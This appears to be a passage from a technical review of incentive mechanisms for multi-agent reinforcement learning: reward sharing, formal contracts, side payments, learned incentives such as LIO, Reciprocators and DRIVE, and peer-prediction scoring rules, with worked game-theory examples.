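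Some games need unequal sharing for another reason. In one three-player game, welfare is highest when exactly one player defects. Equal sharing treats the players alike, so it can't single out the one who should defect. An unequal pattern in which each player keeps 3/11 of its reward can make the best outcome dominant, but only after the players have agreed on who will defect.

Finding the best pattern requires the complete payoff table. Willis and colleagues compute this pattern with a linear program, which finds the largest share that every agent can keep without any agent gaining by defecting in any situation. The number of situations grows exponentially with the number of players. On a laptop, the calculation took 0.02 seconds for eight players and 86 seconds for seventeen. For thirty players, the payoff table alone would contain about 30 billion numbers.

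Agents also have to be willing to join. In the three-player game where cooperation gives 1.5 to each of the others, suppose two players share with each other and the third stays out. The pair will still cooperate if each keeps a little less than 3/5 of its own reward, and each earns 1.5. The outsider defects and earns 4, but would earn only 3 by joining. The agreement is therefore safe only if a single refusal cancels it. Even that may not be enough in a game like Chicken, where a player does best by holding firm while the other yields. Willis and colleagues point out that a player who is sure the other will yield expects 4 without an agreement and 3 with one, so it will refuse.

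### The self-interest level of larger games

Most games that learning agents play have no payoff table. Willis, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas*, therefore estimated the level by training agents in three games from Melting Pot, a collection of simulated worlds for several agents. In Commons Harvest, seven agents pick apples that grow back more slowly as a patch empties, and not at all once it is bare. In Clean Up, apples grow only while the seven agents keep a river clean. In Externality Mushrooms, five agents choose between mushrooms that feed the eater and mushrooms that feed others.

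The agents first trained on their own rewards, with players joining one at a time. In Commons Harvest, up to four players shared the apples well, but five or more stripped the patches bare. Willis and colleagues then lowered s in steps and trained for 18 million moves at each step, in five separate runs. They started from selfish habits because, if agents abandon them at a given s, cooperation at that level probably doesn't depend on a lucky start. They estimated s* as the largest s at which the group's reward was not statistically worse than the best they measured.

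| Fraction kept (s) | Commons Harvest, group reward | Clean Up, group reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0.33 | 295 | 3,646 |
| 0.29 | 540 | 4,173 |
| 0.25 | 510 | 4,613 |
| 0.22 | 524 | 4,289 |

This puts s* between 0.29 and 0.33 in Commons Harvest and between 0.25 and 0.29 in Clean Up. With seven agents, an equal split would leave each with 0.14, so agents can keep about twice that and still cooperate. The Commons Harvest threshold is sharp, but the Clean Up threshold is less certain because the shortfall at 0.29 had a p-value of 0.06 and the test used a cutoff of 0.1. With the more usual cutoff of 0.05, the estimate would move up to the next interval. One Clean Up agent cleaned full-time, picked no apples, and got its reward from its share of the other agents' apples.

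An s* measured this way describes what particular learners achieve, which may be well short of the global optimum. Even after sharing, the seven agents in Commons Harvest together collected less than a single trained agent collected alone. With rewards fully pooled, they would all have earned more if six of them had stood in an empty corner while the seventh collected. Groups whose training began from agents that had never met another player also learned to cooperate at an s slightly above the estimated level, but more slowly.

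In both games, these fresh agents did best at s* and somewhat worse when they pooled all their rewards. Willis and colleagues suggest that an agent learns more easily when its own actions still have a visible effect on its reward. If so, sharing more than necessary brings back the credit assignment problem.

Reward sharing slightly lowered the group's reward in Externality Mushrooms, which turned out not to be a social dilemma. Each kind of mushroom spreads when someone eats it, so even a selfish agent does best in the long run by eating the kind that feeds everyone. Agents trained with all five players from the start did not learn to do this because the benefit arrives many steps later, but agents trained with a gradually growing group did.

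### Contracts that everyone accepts

A sharing agreement applies one fraction to every reward, whatever the agent did to earn it. In *Formal Contracts Mitigate Social Dilemmas in Multi-Agent RL*, Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell (2022) instead let agents sign contracts that specify how much each agent pays or receives for every combination of state and joint action. These transfers sum to zero. One agent proposes a contract before play begins, and the others accept or reject it. The contract binds them for the whole game if all accept; otherwise, they play the original game.

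The theorem concerns subgame-perfect equilibria, in which each agent's plan remains a best response from every point the game could reach, including after an agent rejects a contract. If the agents can observe the full state and the set of available contracts is rich enough, every subgame-perfect equilibrium of the game with contracts has the highest possible welfare. This is stronger than making the global optimum an equilibrium, because it also rules out equilibria with lower welfare.

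The proposer in effect makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer. Let dⱼ be what agent j would earn if the agents played without a contract. Agent j accepts any contract that gives it more than dⱼ, so the proposer has no reason to offer more than slightly above dⱼ. The proposer keeps the rest, which is nearly W minus the sum of the others' dⱼ. It cannot change the dⱼ, so it earns the most by proposing a contract that maximises W. A rich set of contracts guarantees that such a contract exists, because it includes fines large enough to deter any departure from the best joint policy. Full observability lets the contract attach those fines to the right actions.

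In the prisoner's dilemma, both agents earn a reward of 1 without a contract. Agent 1 might propose a contract under which agent 2 gives it 2 if both cooperate, and an agent that defects alone gives its entire reward of 5 to the other.

| Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Original rewards | Rewards under the contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperates | Cooperates | 3, 3 | 5, 1 |
| Cooperates | Defects | 0, 5 | 5, 0 |
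| Defects | Cooperates | 5, 0 | 0, 5 |
| Defects | Defects | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

Cooperation is now dominant for both agents, and welfare reaches 6. The theorem guarantees an efficient outcome but not a fair one. Here the agent that wrote the contract takes the whole gain, and agent 2 earns exactly what it would have earned under mutual defection.

Christoffersen and colleagues tested contracts with up to eight agents, in one-move games and in simulations of traffic, pollution and a shared resource. These contracts were far simpler than the theorem allows. In the pollution game, for example, the agents agreed only on how much the others would pay an agent for each piece of waste it removed. Such contracts raised the group's reward above that of separately trained agents, but learning to negotiate them was difficult. An agent cannot tell whether a contract is worth accepting until everyone has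 learned how to behave under it, and nobody learns that while the agents keep rejecting contracts. The training method therefore begins by imposing contracts drawn at random, so that the agents learn to act under each one before they learn which to propose and accept.

The journal version, *Formal contracts mitigate social dilemmas in multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Haupt, Christoffersen and colleagues, 2024), adds that richer sets of contracts lead to higher welfare even when agents see only part of the state. However, this result no longer guarantees the global optimum, and a larger set takes longer to explore. *Principal-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) takes a related approach, in which a separate party, the principal, pays agents for outcomes it can observe. The paper applies this approach to a social dilemma that lasts many steps.

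Contracts and reward sharing both assume that someone enforces the transfers. Enforcement is easy in training, where a designer moves the rewards in code. Between agents that belong to different firms, it requires a court or software that executes the payments automatically. The agents also need a currency that they all value equally. *CoopEval*, which has language model agents write and propose contracts, notes that such transfers are often impossible. For instance, an owner who is attached to an object cannot pass on that attachment by giving the object away.

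### Promises that backfire

The theorem allows only one agent to propose, and that restriction matters. *Maximizing Social Welfare with Side Payments* (Geffner, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2025) reviews an older result by the economists Matthew Jackson and Simon Wilkie, which shows that promises of payment may lower welfare if players can promise each other unlimited amounts and nobody can object. The paper illustrates this with two drivers heading towards each other. Each cell lists driver 1's reward first.

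| | Driver 2 swerves | Driver 2 goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| **Driver 1 swerves** | 0, 0 | 1, 2 |
| **Driver 1 goes straight** | 2, 0 | −10, −10 |

In the best outcome, driver 1 swerves and driver 2 goes straight, for a welfare of 3. But driver 1 can promise to pay driver 2 a sum of 20 if that happens. Swerving while driver 2 goes straight would then leave driver 1 with −19, which is worse than a crash, so going straight becomes dominant for driver 1 and driver 2 has to swerve. Driver 1 earns 2 instead of 1 and never pays the 20, while welfare falls to 2. The promise works as a threat, which driver 2 could have refused under a rule of unanimous acceptance.

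Geffner and colleagues describe work by Dov Monderer and Moshe Tennenholtz in which an outside party turns an existing equilibrium into a dominant choice by promising payments only for outcomes that will then not occur. In the stag hunt, a promise of 2.5 to anyone who hunts the stag alone raises that hunter's reward from 1 to 3.5. Hunting stag then gives a higher reward than the 3 for hunting hare, whatever the partner does. If the hunters believe the promise, both hunt the stag and the outsider pays nothing. In the prisoner's dilemma, the outsider would have to pay because mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium. Each cooperator would need 2, and the total of 4 equals everything that cooperation adds to welfare.

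Geffner and colleagues propose that players who promise payments to each other do so in small steps. In each round, every player may commit to pay at most a small fixed amount for each outcome, and the promises continue only while everyone agrees to go on. In one of their games, both players earn 0 at the only equilibrium, while another outcome would give 10 to player 1 and −3 to player 2. Player 1 promises to pay player 2 an additional 1 for that outcome in each of seven rounds, which would bring the rewards to 3 and 4. If either player departs from the plan, the promises stop and both return to the equilibrium worth 0. Neither gains by departing, because a single step is too small to eliminate that equilibrium.

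Geffner and colleagues prove that, outside some degenerate cases, this procedure can support any division of the maximum welfare that leaves every player better off than at the original equilibrium. But the players still have to settle on one division. Player 1, for example, would prefer six rounds, which would have given 4 to player 1 and 3 to player 2. The procedure also leaves some inefficient equilibria in place, and Geffner and colleagues do not prove that players will find a good one.

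## Incentives learned while the agents learn

The methods in the previous section fix payment rules before training begins, and usually need a payoff table, a simulator or a set of contracts to do so. The methods in this section instead search for good payments while the agents receiving them are still learning. The main difficulty is that a payment changes what the recipient learns, so its benefit appears only after one or more updates. The methods differ mainly in how they handle this delay. Most have no proof that cooperation is a best response, and most experiments test agents only with their training partners.

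### A planner that looks one update ahead

*Adaptive Mechanism Design* (Baumann, Graepel and Shawe-Taylor, 2018) uses a planner that sees what the agents do and adds a positive or negative payment to each agent's reward. The planner tries to raise welfare W, excluding the payments. With unlimited funds, it could give every agent the summed reward described in the first section, but it looks for smaller payments that still work.

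Let θᵢ be the numbers that determine agent i's policy, ψ the numbers that determine the planner's payments, and Pᵢ the total payment that agent i can expect. The planner repeats three steps:

1. It predicts each agent's next update. An agent that follows the slope of its own reward changes θᵢ by Δθᵢ = λᵢ∇ᵢ(Jᵢ + Pᵢ), where λᵢ is its step size and ∇ᵢ is the slope with respect to θᵢ.
2. It estimates welfare after all the updates as W(θ) + Σᵢ Δθᵢ · ∇ᵢW.
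3. It changes ψ in the direction that raises this estimate. Only the payments depend on ψ, so the change is proportional to Σᵢ λᵢ(∇ψ∇ᵢPᵢ)ᵀ∇ᵢW.

The planner therefore pays more for whatever moves an agent's policy in a direction that helps the group. For example, suppose a prisoner's dilemma pays 3 each for mutual cooperation, 1 each for mutual defection, 4 to a lone defector and 0 to the other player. If the agents cooperate with probabilities x and y, the first agent's expected reward is 1 + 3y − x and welfare is 2 + 2x + 2y. Raising x lowers the first agent's reward but increases welfare. If the planner pays c for each act of cooperation, the slope of that agent's reward with respect to x becomes c − 1. The planner gains by raising c, and the agent learns to cooperate more once c exceeds 1.

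The planner can make this calculation only if it knows each agent's parameters and step size and the agents learn by simple gradient steps. Baumann and colleagues suggest that a planner that cannot see the parameters could estimate them from the agents' actions, but they left testing this to future work.

In the experiments, two agents played 4,000 rounds, starting with a 25% chance of cooperating. In some runs the planner then stopped and the agents played another 4,000 rounds. The table gives the final probability that both cooperate, averaged over ten runs.

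| Game | No planner | With planner | After the planner stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 0.004% | 98.7% | 0.48% |
| Chicken | 3.7% | 99.0% | 53.8% |
| Stag hunt | 0.004% | 99.1% | 99.6% |

Of the three games, only the stag hunt stayed fully cooperative, because only there is mutual cooperation an equilibrium without added rewards. A temporary bonus can move agents to an equilibrium that already exists, but the other two games need a permanent incentive, though its total size can be small. In the prisoner's dilemma, the planner first rewarded cooperation and later switched to punishing defection. By then the agents rarely defected, so the planner changed their rewards by almost nothing.

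When Baumann and colleagues required the payments to sum to zero, mutual cooperation fell to 91.4% in the prisoner's dilemma and 69.2% in the stag hunt. The spread of the stag hunt results is consistent with seven successful runs and three failures. The requirement limits the planner because a transfer between the hunters cannot make hunting hare together less attractive to both. Estimating slopes from sampled play instead of using exact ones reduced cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma to 61.3%, a larger drop than the zero-sum requirement caused, and raised the average payment per round from 0.77 to 3.31.

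*Social World Model-Augmented Mechanism Design Policy Learning* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes a planner that does not need access to the agents' internal workings. One network infers each agent's hidden traits, such as skills or preferences, from its behaviour, and another predicts how the group would respond to a rule such as a tax. The planner trained on these predictions and achieved higher total rewards than other learned planners in tax design, team coordination and choosing sites for facilities. The method assumes that each agent has fixed traits that determine its response to a given rule, so it does not model how the agents learn.

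The designer may also not know which behaviour to reward. Chacon-Chamorro, Giraldo and Quijano (2026), in *Learning Incentive Structures for Cooperative Resilience in Multi-Agent Systems under Social Dilemmas*, recorded 500 episodes of random play by two agents in an apple-picking game in which many apples vanish halfway through. They ranked the episodes by how well the group coped and fitted a reward that gives higher-ranked episodes a higher total. They then did the same with 400 episodes of random play in a larger game with four agents. Agents trained on this second reward plus their own apple count ate the last apple in 6 of 50 test episodes, compared with 25 of 50 for agents trained on the apple count alone. The best version relied on hand-chosen features, such as each agent's distance to the nearest apple, and the method requires a full view of the game.

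### Agents that pay each other

A planner needs the authority to reward every agent. *Learning to Incentivize Other Learning Agents* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2020) removes the planner and lets the agents reward one another. In its method, Learning to Incentivize Others (LIO), each agent has an ordinary policy and a separate incentive function. The incentive function is a neural network that takes the other agents' actions as input and outputs a reward for each of them, between zero and a fixed maximum. The agent trains its policy on all the rewards it receives, but it trains its incentive function to raise its own original reward, so any benefit to the group is a by-product.

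The agents first play an episode and hand out rewards. Each recipient j then updates its policy from θⱼ to θ̂ⱼ, and the agents play a second episode with the new policies. Finally, each agent i changes the parameters ψᵢ of its incentive function in proportion to

Σⱼ≠ᵢ (∇ψᵢ θ̂ⱼ)ᵀ ∇θ̂ⱼ Jᵢ − α∇ψᵢ Lᵢ.

The first factor in the sum is the effect of the payments on recipient j's new policy, and the second is the effect of that policy on agent i's own reward. Lᵢ is the total that agent i gave away, and α sets how heavily that total is penalized. LIO's rule uses the payer's own reward where the planner's rule uses welfare. The payer in LIO also waits for the recipients to update, whereas the planner predicts their updates.

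Computing the first factor requires knowing the recipients' parameters and how they learn. Yang and colleagues also tested a version in which each agent estimates the others' parameters from their actions. This version was slower, and it still requires access to the others' observations and rewards.

They prove convergence for one game, a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which defecting always gains an agent 1 and each agent gains 2 when the other cooperates. Suppose one agent gives the other a reward of c for cooperating and d for defecting. The recipient becomes more cooperative whenever c − d exceeds 1. Because the giver gains 2 when the recipient cooperates, each update raises c and lowers d by the same amount. The difference eventually exceeds 1, and both agents learn to cooperate.

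The proof covers the learning process as well as the equilibria, but it assumes that both agents use LIO and ignore past moves. It also leaves out the penalty for giving incentives, as did the experiment on this game, which set α to zero. Yang and colleagues say that a general analysis is hard because the incentives keep changing the set of equilibria while the agents learn.

In the experiment, two LIO agents came close to full cooperation. When an LIO agent was paired with an ordinary learner, it rewarded the learner for cooperating but defected itself.

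The main test was a game called Escape Room, in which a door opens only if enough agents pull a lever. An agent loses 1 point for moving to the lever and gains 10 for leaving through the open door. Two LIO agents approached the best total of 9, and three agents, two of whom had to pull the lever, approached the best total of 8. Ordinary learners ended with negative totals. Some could also give rewards as an extra action, but their results varied widely across the 20 runs. Ordinary reinforcement learning counts only what happens within an episode, while a gift benefits the giver in later episodes.

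In another version, only one agent could use the door and only the other could pull the lever. A LIO agent taught an ordinary learner to pull it, and their total reward again came close to 9, the best possible. But the learner's average reward stayed below zero, even including the rewards it received from the LIO agent. It could have earned zero by standing still, so pulling the lever was not its best response. Yang and colleagues explain that once the learner had a habit of pulling the lever and explored less, the LIO agent's rewards no longer had to make up for the penalty for pulling it. A learner that kept exploring might have learned to stop.

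LIO also did well in small versions of Clean Up, the river-cleaning game from the previous section. One of the two agents specialised in cleaning, while the other picked nearly all the apples and gave the cleaner some reward. Together they collected almost as much as agents that a central program trained on their joint reward. However, α was 0.0001 in this game, so the incentive function was penalised for only a ten-thousandth of the reward it gave away. Agents might give much less if the full amount came out of their own rewards.

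Yang and colleagues found that a high α drives incentives to zero before agents can learn what those incentives achieve, while an α of zero can lead to large incentives that serve no purpose. They suggest adjusting α during training. They acknowledge that recipients cannot refuse an incentive and that how to stop an agent from using its incentive function to exploit others remains an open problem.

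### Reciprocity through ordinary actions

Many games have no way to make payments, but an agent can still reward or punish another through its ordinary moves. *Reciprocal Reward Influence Encourages Cooperation From Self-Interested Agents* (Zhou, Hong and Kao, 2024) introduces agents called Reciprocators, which receive a bonus for returning help with help and harm with harm. The bonus changes only the Reciprocator's own reward, so it affects a partner by changing how the Reciprocator treats that partner.

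The method first measures the influence of one agent's action on another. This is the other agent's expected return after that action, minus its average expected return over the actions that the first agent usually takes. The calculation resembles the difference reward, with an agent's usual behaviour as the default action. The Reciprocator then keeps a running balance with each partner:

new balance = old balance + partner's influence on it − its influence on the partner.

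The bonus at each step is the balance from the previous step multiplied by the Reciprocator's current influence on the partner. It is positive when the balance and the influence have the same sign.

This example uses the prisoner's dilemma from the first section, counts only the current round, and assumes that both agents have been cooperating half the time. In the first round, the partner cooperates and the Reciprocator defects. The Reciprocator earns 5, compared with an average of 3 over the partner's usual choices, so the partner's influence is +2. The partner earns 0 instead of an average of 1.5, so the Reciprocator's influence is −1.5. The balance becomes 2 − (−1.5) = 3.5. If the partner cooperates again, the Reciprocator's influence is +1.5 if it cooperates and −1.5 if it defects. Multiplying by the balance gives a bonus of 5.25 for cooperating and −5.25 for defecting, before any bonus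 weight. The difference of 10.5 outweighs the 2 it would gain by exploiting its partner again.

The Reciprocator needs access to the full state and to everyone's actions and rewards, but not to its partners' learning rules. By contrast, methods that calculate another agent's next update usually assume a simple learning rule that modern agents rarely use.

Zhou and colleagues paired Reciprocators with several kinds of learner in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which steady mutual cooperation gives each player about −1 and steady mutual defection about −2. Two ordinary learners earned −1.98 each. When a Reciprocator played an ordinary learner, the Reciprocator earned −1.03 and its partner −1.06. The hardest opponent was a method that practises beforehand on many complete training runs of its opponent. It earned −0.65 against an ordinary learner, which earned −1.88, but only −0.98 against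 a Reciprocator, which earned −1.06.

These results come from exact calculations of the expected rewards. With sampled play, cooperation rose and fell in cycles. Once the Reciprocator's partner, an ordinary learner, cooperates predictably, its usual action and its actual action are the same, so its measured influence falls to zero. The bonus then fades, and the Reciprocator starts to exploit its partner. The partner defects more often, its influence grows again, and the bonus returns, which leads the Reciprocator to cooperate again.

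In Coins, a grid game in which picking up another agent's coin earns a point but lowers that agent's score, two Reciprocators learned to collect mainly their own coins. They earned about 8 points per 32 steps, compared with about 2 for LOLA when it had to estimate the opponent's policy. LOLA is a 2018 method in which an agent shapes its opponent's next update through its own moves. Zhou and colleagues argue that giving both agents a bonus does not turn the dilemma into a cooperative game, because the bonus rewards influence over the partner, which may or may not take a cooperative form. Their results with ordinary learners support this, since those partners received no bonus and still came to collect more of their own coins. Zhou and colleagues chose the bonus weight by hand and name this as a limitation, because a poor choice can sacrifice either the agent's reward or its influence.

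### When the task rewards change size

A payment that is large enough at first may become too small if the task rewards grow. In the prisoner's dilemma from the first section, a transfer from a lone defector to its victim has to reach 2 before mutual cooperation becomes an equilibrium. If every task reward is ten times as large, the transfer has to reach 20, even though the game is strategically the same. Any bonus with a fixed weight has this problem, including the one in truthful self-play, a peer-prediction method discussed later.

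*Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards* (Altmann, Phan and colleagues, 2026) presents DRIVE, a scheme that adjusts payments automatically. When an agent does at least as well as it expected, it sends its latest reward to its neighbours as a request. Each neighbour replies with its own average reward in the current stage of training minus the number it received. The requesting agent adds the lowest reply it receives to its reward, and each neighbour subtracts the lowest reply it sent from its own reward.

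Suppose one agent keeps defecting against a cooperator. The defector reports 5, the cooperator's average is 0, and the reply is −5. The defector ends up with 0 and the cooperator with 5, so the two have swapped rewards. When both make the same choice, the difference is zero and nothing changes. An agent's reward is then:

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3 | 5 |
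| **Defect** | 0 | 1 |

Cooperation is now dominant. In effect, this is the transfer from the first section with a weight of 5, the gap between the lone defector's reward and its victim's. That gap scales with the task rewards, so nobody has to retune the weight. Altmann and colleagues prove that multiplying all rewards by the same positive factor or adding the same constant to them leaves cooperation dominant.

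The proof assumes that the victim's average has already fallen to 0, which takes time. If two agents have long cooperated, the victim's average is close to 3 at the first defection, so the reply is about −2 and the defector keeps about 3, nearly what it would have earned by cooperating. DRIVE therefore punishes repeated defection much more than a single lapse. Altmann and colleagues chose the average so that one lucky or unlucky step would not cause a large transfer. They also say their theorem concerns incentives and does not guarantee that learners will converge.

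The researchers compared DRIVE with LIO and with MATE, in which agents exchange tokens of a fixed value, in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, two versions of Coins and a harvesting game for twelve agents. They ran each method 20 times in each setting. While the rewards stayed constant, agents using DRIVE or MATE cooperated most in the larger games, with MATE slightly ahead in the harvesting game. They then changed the size of the rewards during training in four ways: a steady rise, a decay towards zero, a rise in steps and an irregular swing. The first three had little effect on DRIVE. The irregular swing caused brief dips whenever the rewards came close to zero, because the dilemma then almost disappears. MATE withstood only the steady rise in the harvesting game and sometimes did worse than agents with no bonus. LIO held up in the four-agent version of Coins but deteriorated elsewhere.

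The comparison is somewhat unfair to LIO. In the prisoner's dilemma, its payments could not exceed 3, but the stepwise schedule multiplied all rewards by at least ten, which raised the gain from defecting from 1 to at least 10. No payment within the limit could have offset that gain, however well the network learned. Part of LIO's failure therefore comes from the limit, and raising the limit along with the rewards might have prevented some of it.

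DRIVE has its own weakness, because it depends on agents reporting their rewards. A defector that sends no request keeps its 5, and its victim keeps 0. Altmann and colleagues reply that such an agent gives up the benefits of the exchange and gains no stable advantage. This is unconvincing in the two-agent dilemma, where cooperating agents gain nothing from requests and a silent defector loses nothing. For larger groups, they argue that the scheme loses effectiveness only gradually, because one honest neighbour is enough to penalise a defector that sends requests. They concede that no scheme based on agents' own reports can punish a silent defector. DRIVE therefore needs someone to enforce it, like the contracts in the previous section.

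### Taking turns in an energy market

Perera, de Nijs and Garcia (2026), in *Hybrid Human-Agent Social Dilemmas in Energy Markets*, studied software agents that schedule household appliances. In their example, two consumers each want to run a 5-kilowatt appliance for ten hours, starting at the same time. Electricity costs $5 per kilowatt-hour when total demand is at or below 5 kilowatts and $10 when it is higher. If both start at their preferred time, each pays $500. Starting one hour later would save a consumer $25 in electricity but cause $30 of inconvenience, so neither delays. If one consumer waited the full ten hours, that consumer's electricity and inconvenience would come to $550 and the other would pay $250, reducing the combined total from $1,000 to $800.

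The consumers could do better by taking turns. In a simplified version of the game, each bears a cost of 1 when both use the preferred time. If only one moves away, that one bears 1 + p and the other bears nothing, where p is between 0 and 1. When they take turns, each bears an average cost of (1 + p)/2 per round, which is 0.75 when p = 0.5. Taking turns is an equilibrium if the discount factor γ exceeds p, but both always using the preferred time is also an equilibrium.

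The bonus encourages agents to choose the first of these equilibria. An agent receives it only if it has given up some of its own advantage and both its own cost and everyone else's are below their recent averages. The amount is

Ω × (cost of cooperating) / (the agent's total cost),

where Ω is a large constant and the cost of cooperating is what the agent lost by not playing its best response. The agent can calculate all of this from its own schedule, total demand and prices, without knowing its neighbours' preferences.

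Perera and colleagues ran 1,000 simulations of two large populations in which more successful strategies spread, with p = 0.5 and random starting points. At γ = 0.51, most runs without the bonus ended with everyone using the preferred time. With the bonus, the populations learned to take turns, and costs fell by about 25%. Always using the preferred time remained an equilibrium, because an agent that yields to one that never yields back receives no bonus.

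The paper states that the bonus leaves the pure equilibria unchanged. This holds when γ is above p, but the paper also reports that agents take turns when γ is very low. Taking turns is not an equilibrium of the original game in that range, so the bonus has created a new equilibrium. At γ = 0.2, for example, the agent that yields first bears an average discounted cost of 1.25, compared with 1 if nobody yielded. The bonus makes yielding attractive to the agent even though its owner would be better off if the agent did not yield.

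The bonus's effect also depends on the size of the task rewards. Because the bonus is based on a ratio of two costs, it would stay the same if all prices and inconvenience costs rose tenfold, but the savings from selfish scheduling would grow tenfold. The researchers set Ω by hand, at 100 in the population simulations and at 500 or 1,500 in tests with reinforcement learning.

Unlike most researchers who study learned incentives, Perera and colleagues also tested what happens when only some agents use the method. They gave the bonus to only one of two populations. Both ended up with lower costs than when neither had it, but at low values of γ the population without the bonus gained more, because the other was more likely to yield first. Perera and colleagues argue that early users still have no reason for regret, because they do better than they would if nobody adopted the method. Even so,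 a household whose neighbour already has such an agent might save more by not getting one.

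## Peer prediction: paying for truth without knowing it

Peer prediction rewards an agent's report according to how well it predicts what other agents report. It can be used when an agent reports something that only it has seen and no decision follows. DRIVE and VCG don't help in that case, because DRIVE accepts reports without checking them and VCG needs a planner that acts on them. Economists and computer scientists developed peer prediction to get honest reviews of restaurants, products and research proposals. Truthful self-play, covered in the next section, turns it into a bonus for learning agents.

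### Scoring a forecast

Paying for honesty is easier when everyone will eventually learn the answer. A proper scoring rule is a payment for a probability forecast that is highest in expectation when the forecaster states its true belief. The logarithmic rule, for example, pays the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecast gave to the actual outcome. Suppose an agent believes that it will rain with probability p but states q. It expects to score

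p ln q + (1 − p) ln(1 − q).

The slope of this score with respect to q is p/q − (1 − p)/(1 − q). It is positive when q is below p and negative when q is above p, so the agent does best by stating q = p. If p is 0.7, an honest forecast scores −0.61 on average, and a forecast of 0.9 scores −0.76.

Simpler payments can reward exaggeration. Suppose the agent received q if it rained and 1 − q if it stayed dry. The honest forecast of 0.7 would earn 0.58 on average, but a forecast of certain rain would earn 0.70.

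Logarithmic scores are never positive, but adding a constant or multiplying by a positive number doesn't change which forecast is best. But the scores have no lower limit. A forecast that gave the actual outcome a probability of 0.001 scores −6.9. The quadratic rule, which is also proper, avoids such extreme penalties. Its score is twice the probability of the actual outcome, minus the sum of the squared probabilities of all the outcomes.

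### Turning a report into a forecast

Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser (2005), in *Eliciting Informative Feedback*, applied scoring rules to questions whose answers may never become known. Their method uses another agent's report in place of the missing answer. A central party, which they call the centre, runs it in three steps:

1. Each agent privately receives a signal and sends the centre a report of it.
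2. The centre picks a peer for each agent. Treating the agent's report as true, it calculates how likely the peer is to make each possible report.
3. The centre pays the agent a proper score for this forecast, using the peer's actual report as the outcome.

The agent reports only its signal, not a probability. Suppose the peer is honest. If the agent is honest too, the centre's forecast matches the agent's own belief about the peer. If the agent lies, the centre scores a forecast the agent believes is wrong, and a proper scoring rule gives a lower reward for that on average. Honesty is therefore a best response to an honest peer, so honest reporting by everyone is a Bayesian Nash equilibrium.

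Miller and colleagues use an example to show why paying agents to agree would not work. In it, a product is equally likely to be good or bad, and a good one satisfies 85% of buyers while a bad one satisfies 45%. A dissatisfied buyer should think that the product is probably bad, but that the next buyer still has a 54% chance of being satisfied. If the centre paid for agreement, this buyer would claim to be satisfied. Peer prediction instead treats a report of dissatisfaction as a forecast that the next buyer has a 54% chance of being satisfied, which is what the buyer believes. It treats a false report of satisfaction as a forecast of 71%. Under the logarithmic rule, the honest report scores −0.69 on average, and the false one scores about −0.75.

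### What the method assumes

The agents and the centre need a shared prior, so they must agree on how likely each state of the world is and how the signals depend on it. If an agent knows something the centre doesn't, even an honest report leads to a forecast the agent considers wrong, and a false report may produce a better one. Miller and colleagues suggest that agents also report this knowledge, preferably before they receive their signals, but this doesn't solve every case. For example, an economist on a review panel may be able to guess how the computer scientists will judge a proposal. If the centre asks only for the economist's own opinion, the economist may shade it towards that guess.

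The signals must also be correlated, so that each possible signal implies a different forecast of the peer's report. Miller and colleagues show that nearly all probability distributions meet this condition in their model, but the incentive to tell the truth is weak when the forecasts are similar.

An agent must also have no influence over its peer's report, or it could profit by steering it. The centre can prevent this by collecting all the reports before revealing any. If the agents have to report one after another, the centre can score each against the next, but the last agent has no peer and so no reason to be honest. The agent before it then has no reliable peer either, and the incentive to be honest can fail in this way all the way back to the first agent. Miller and colleagues avoid this by keeping the last few reports secret until all of them are in and scoring those agents against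 one another in a ring.

Finally, the basic method assumes that agents care only about their scores. If an agent would gain from a particular false report, the centre can multiply the scores by a number large enough to outweigh the gain. A larger multiplier also makes obtaining a signal worth the effort.

With at least three agents, the centre can make the payments sum to zero. It subtracts from each agent's score another agent's score that the first agent's report cannot affect. As with the subtracted term in VCG, this leaves the agent's best report unchanged.

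### Why identical reports pay best

The two rescuers from the first section can illustrate the main weakness of peer prediction. Each has a private signal that is right 80% of the time, and the victim is equally likely to be behind either door. The signals are both right with probability 0.64 and both wrong with probability 0.04, so they agree with probability 0.68. Suppose the rescuers only have to report their signals, as 1 or 0, and care only about the payment.

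The centre converts a report of 1 into a forecast that the peer will report 1 with probability 0.68, and a report of 0 into a forecast that the peer will report 0 with the same probability. A rescuer therefore scores ln 0.68, or −0.39, if the two reports match and ln 0.32, or −1.14, if they differ. When both rescuers are honest, each scores −0.63 on average. If one reverses its signal while the other is honest, their reports match only 32% of the time and the liar averages −0.90, which is 0.27 less than if it had been honest. Honesty is therefore an equilibrium. If lying raised a rescuer's task reward by 1, the centre would have to multiply the scores by about 3.7 to offset the gain.

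But if both rescuers always report 1, their reports always match and each scores −0.39, the highest score available. Neither gains by switching to 0, which would score −1.14. This is an uninformative equilibrium, because the reports contain no information about the victim. Two agents that care only about reward would prefer it to honesty because it gives them a higher score.

In *Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope and Making Truth-telling Focal* (2016), Kong, Schoenebeck and Ligett classified all the method's equilibria for two possible signals and found between seven and nine. The rescuers' game has nine, including honesty, both agents reversing their signals, two with constant reports and several in which agents randomise.

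A better scoring rule cannot solve this problem for two agents and a single yes-or-no question. Shnayder, Agarwal and colleagues (2016), in *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction*, cite a proof by Radu Jurca and Boi Faltings that some uninformative equilibrium always pays more than honesty in this case. The reason is easy to see when both agents face the same payment rule. Let u(r, r′) be the payment for reporting r when the peer reports r′. If the signals are positively correlated, honesty can be the strict best response to both signals only if

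u(1, 1) > u(0, 1) and u(0, 0) > u(1, 0).

Always reporting 1 is therefore an equilibrium, and so is always reporting 0. Honest agents sometimes disagree, and they then receive u(0, 1) or u(1, 0), each of which is smaller than one of the two payments for agreement. So honest agents earn less on average than the larger payment for agreement, which agents can get every time by all making the report that earns it.

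For larger groups, Kong and colleagues design a scoring rule under which honesty pays more than any other informative equilibrium. They then fine each agent whenever all the others give the same report. Agents cannot affect their own fines, so the equilibria stay the same, but agents who all give the same report now earn less than if they were all honest. The group must be large enough that honest agents rarely all agree. In one of their examples, 30 agents are enough.

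Making the payments sum to zero removes the advantage of identical reports, but it doesn't make honest reports pay more, because the average payment is zero whether everyone is honest or everyone reports 1.

### Subtracting agreement across tasks

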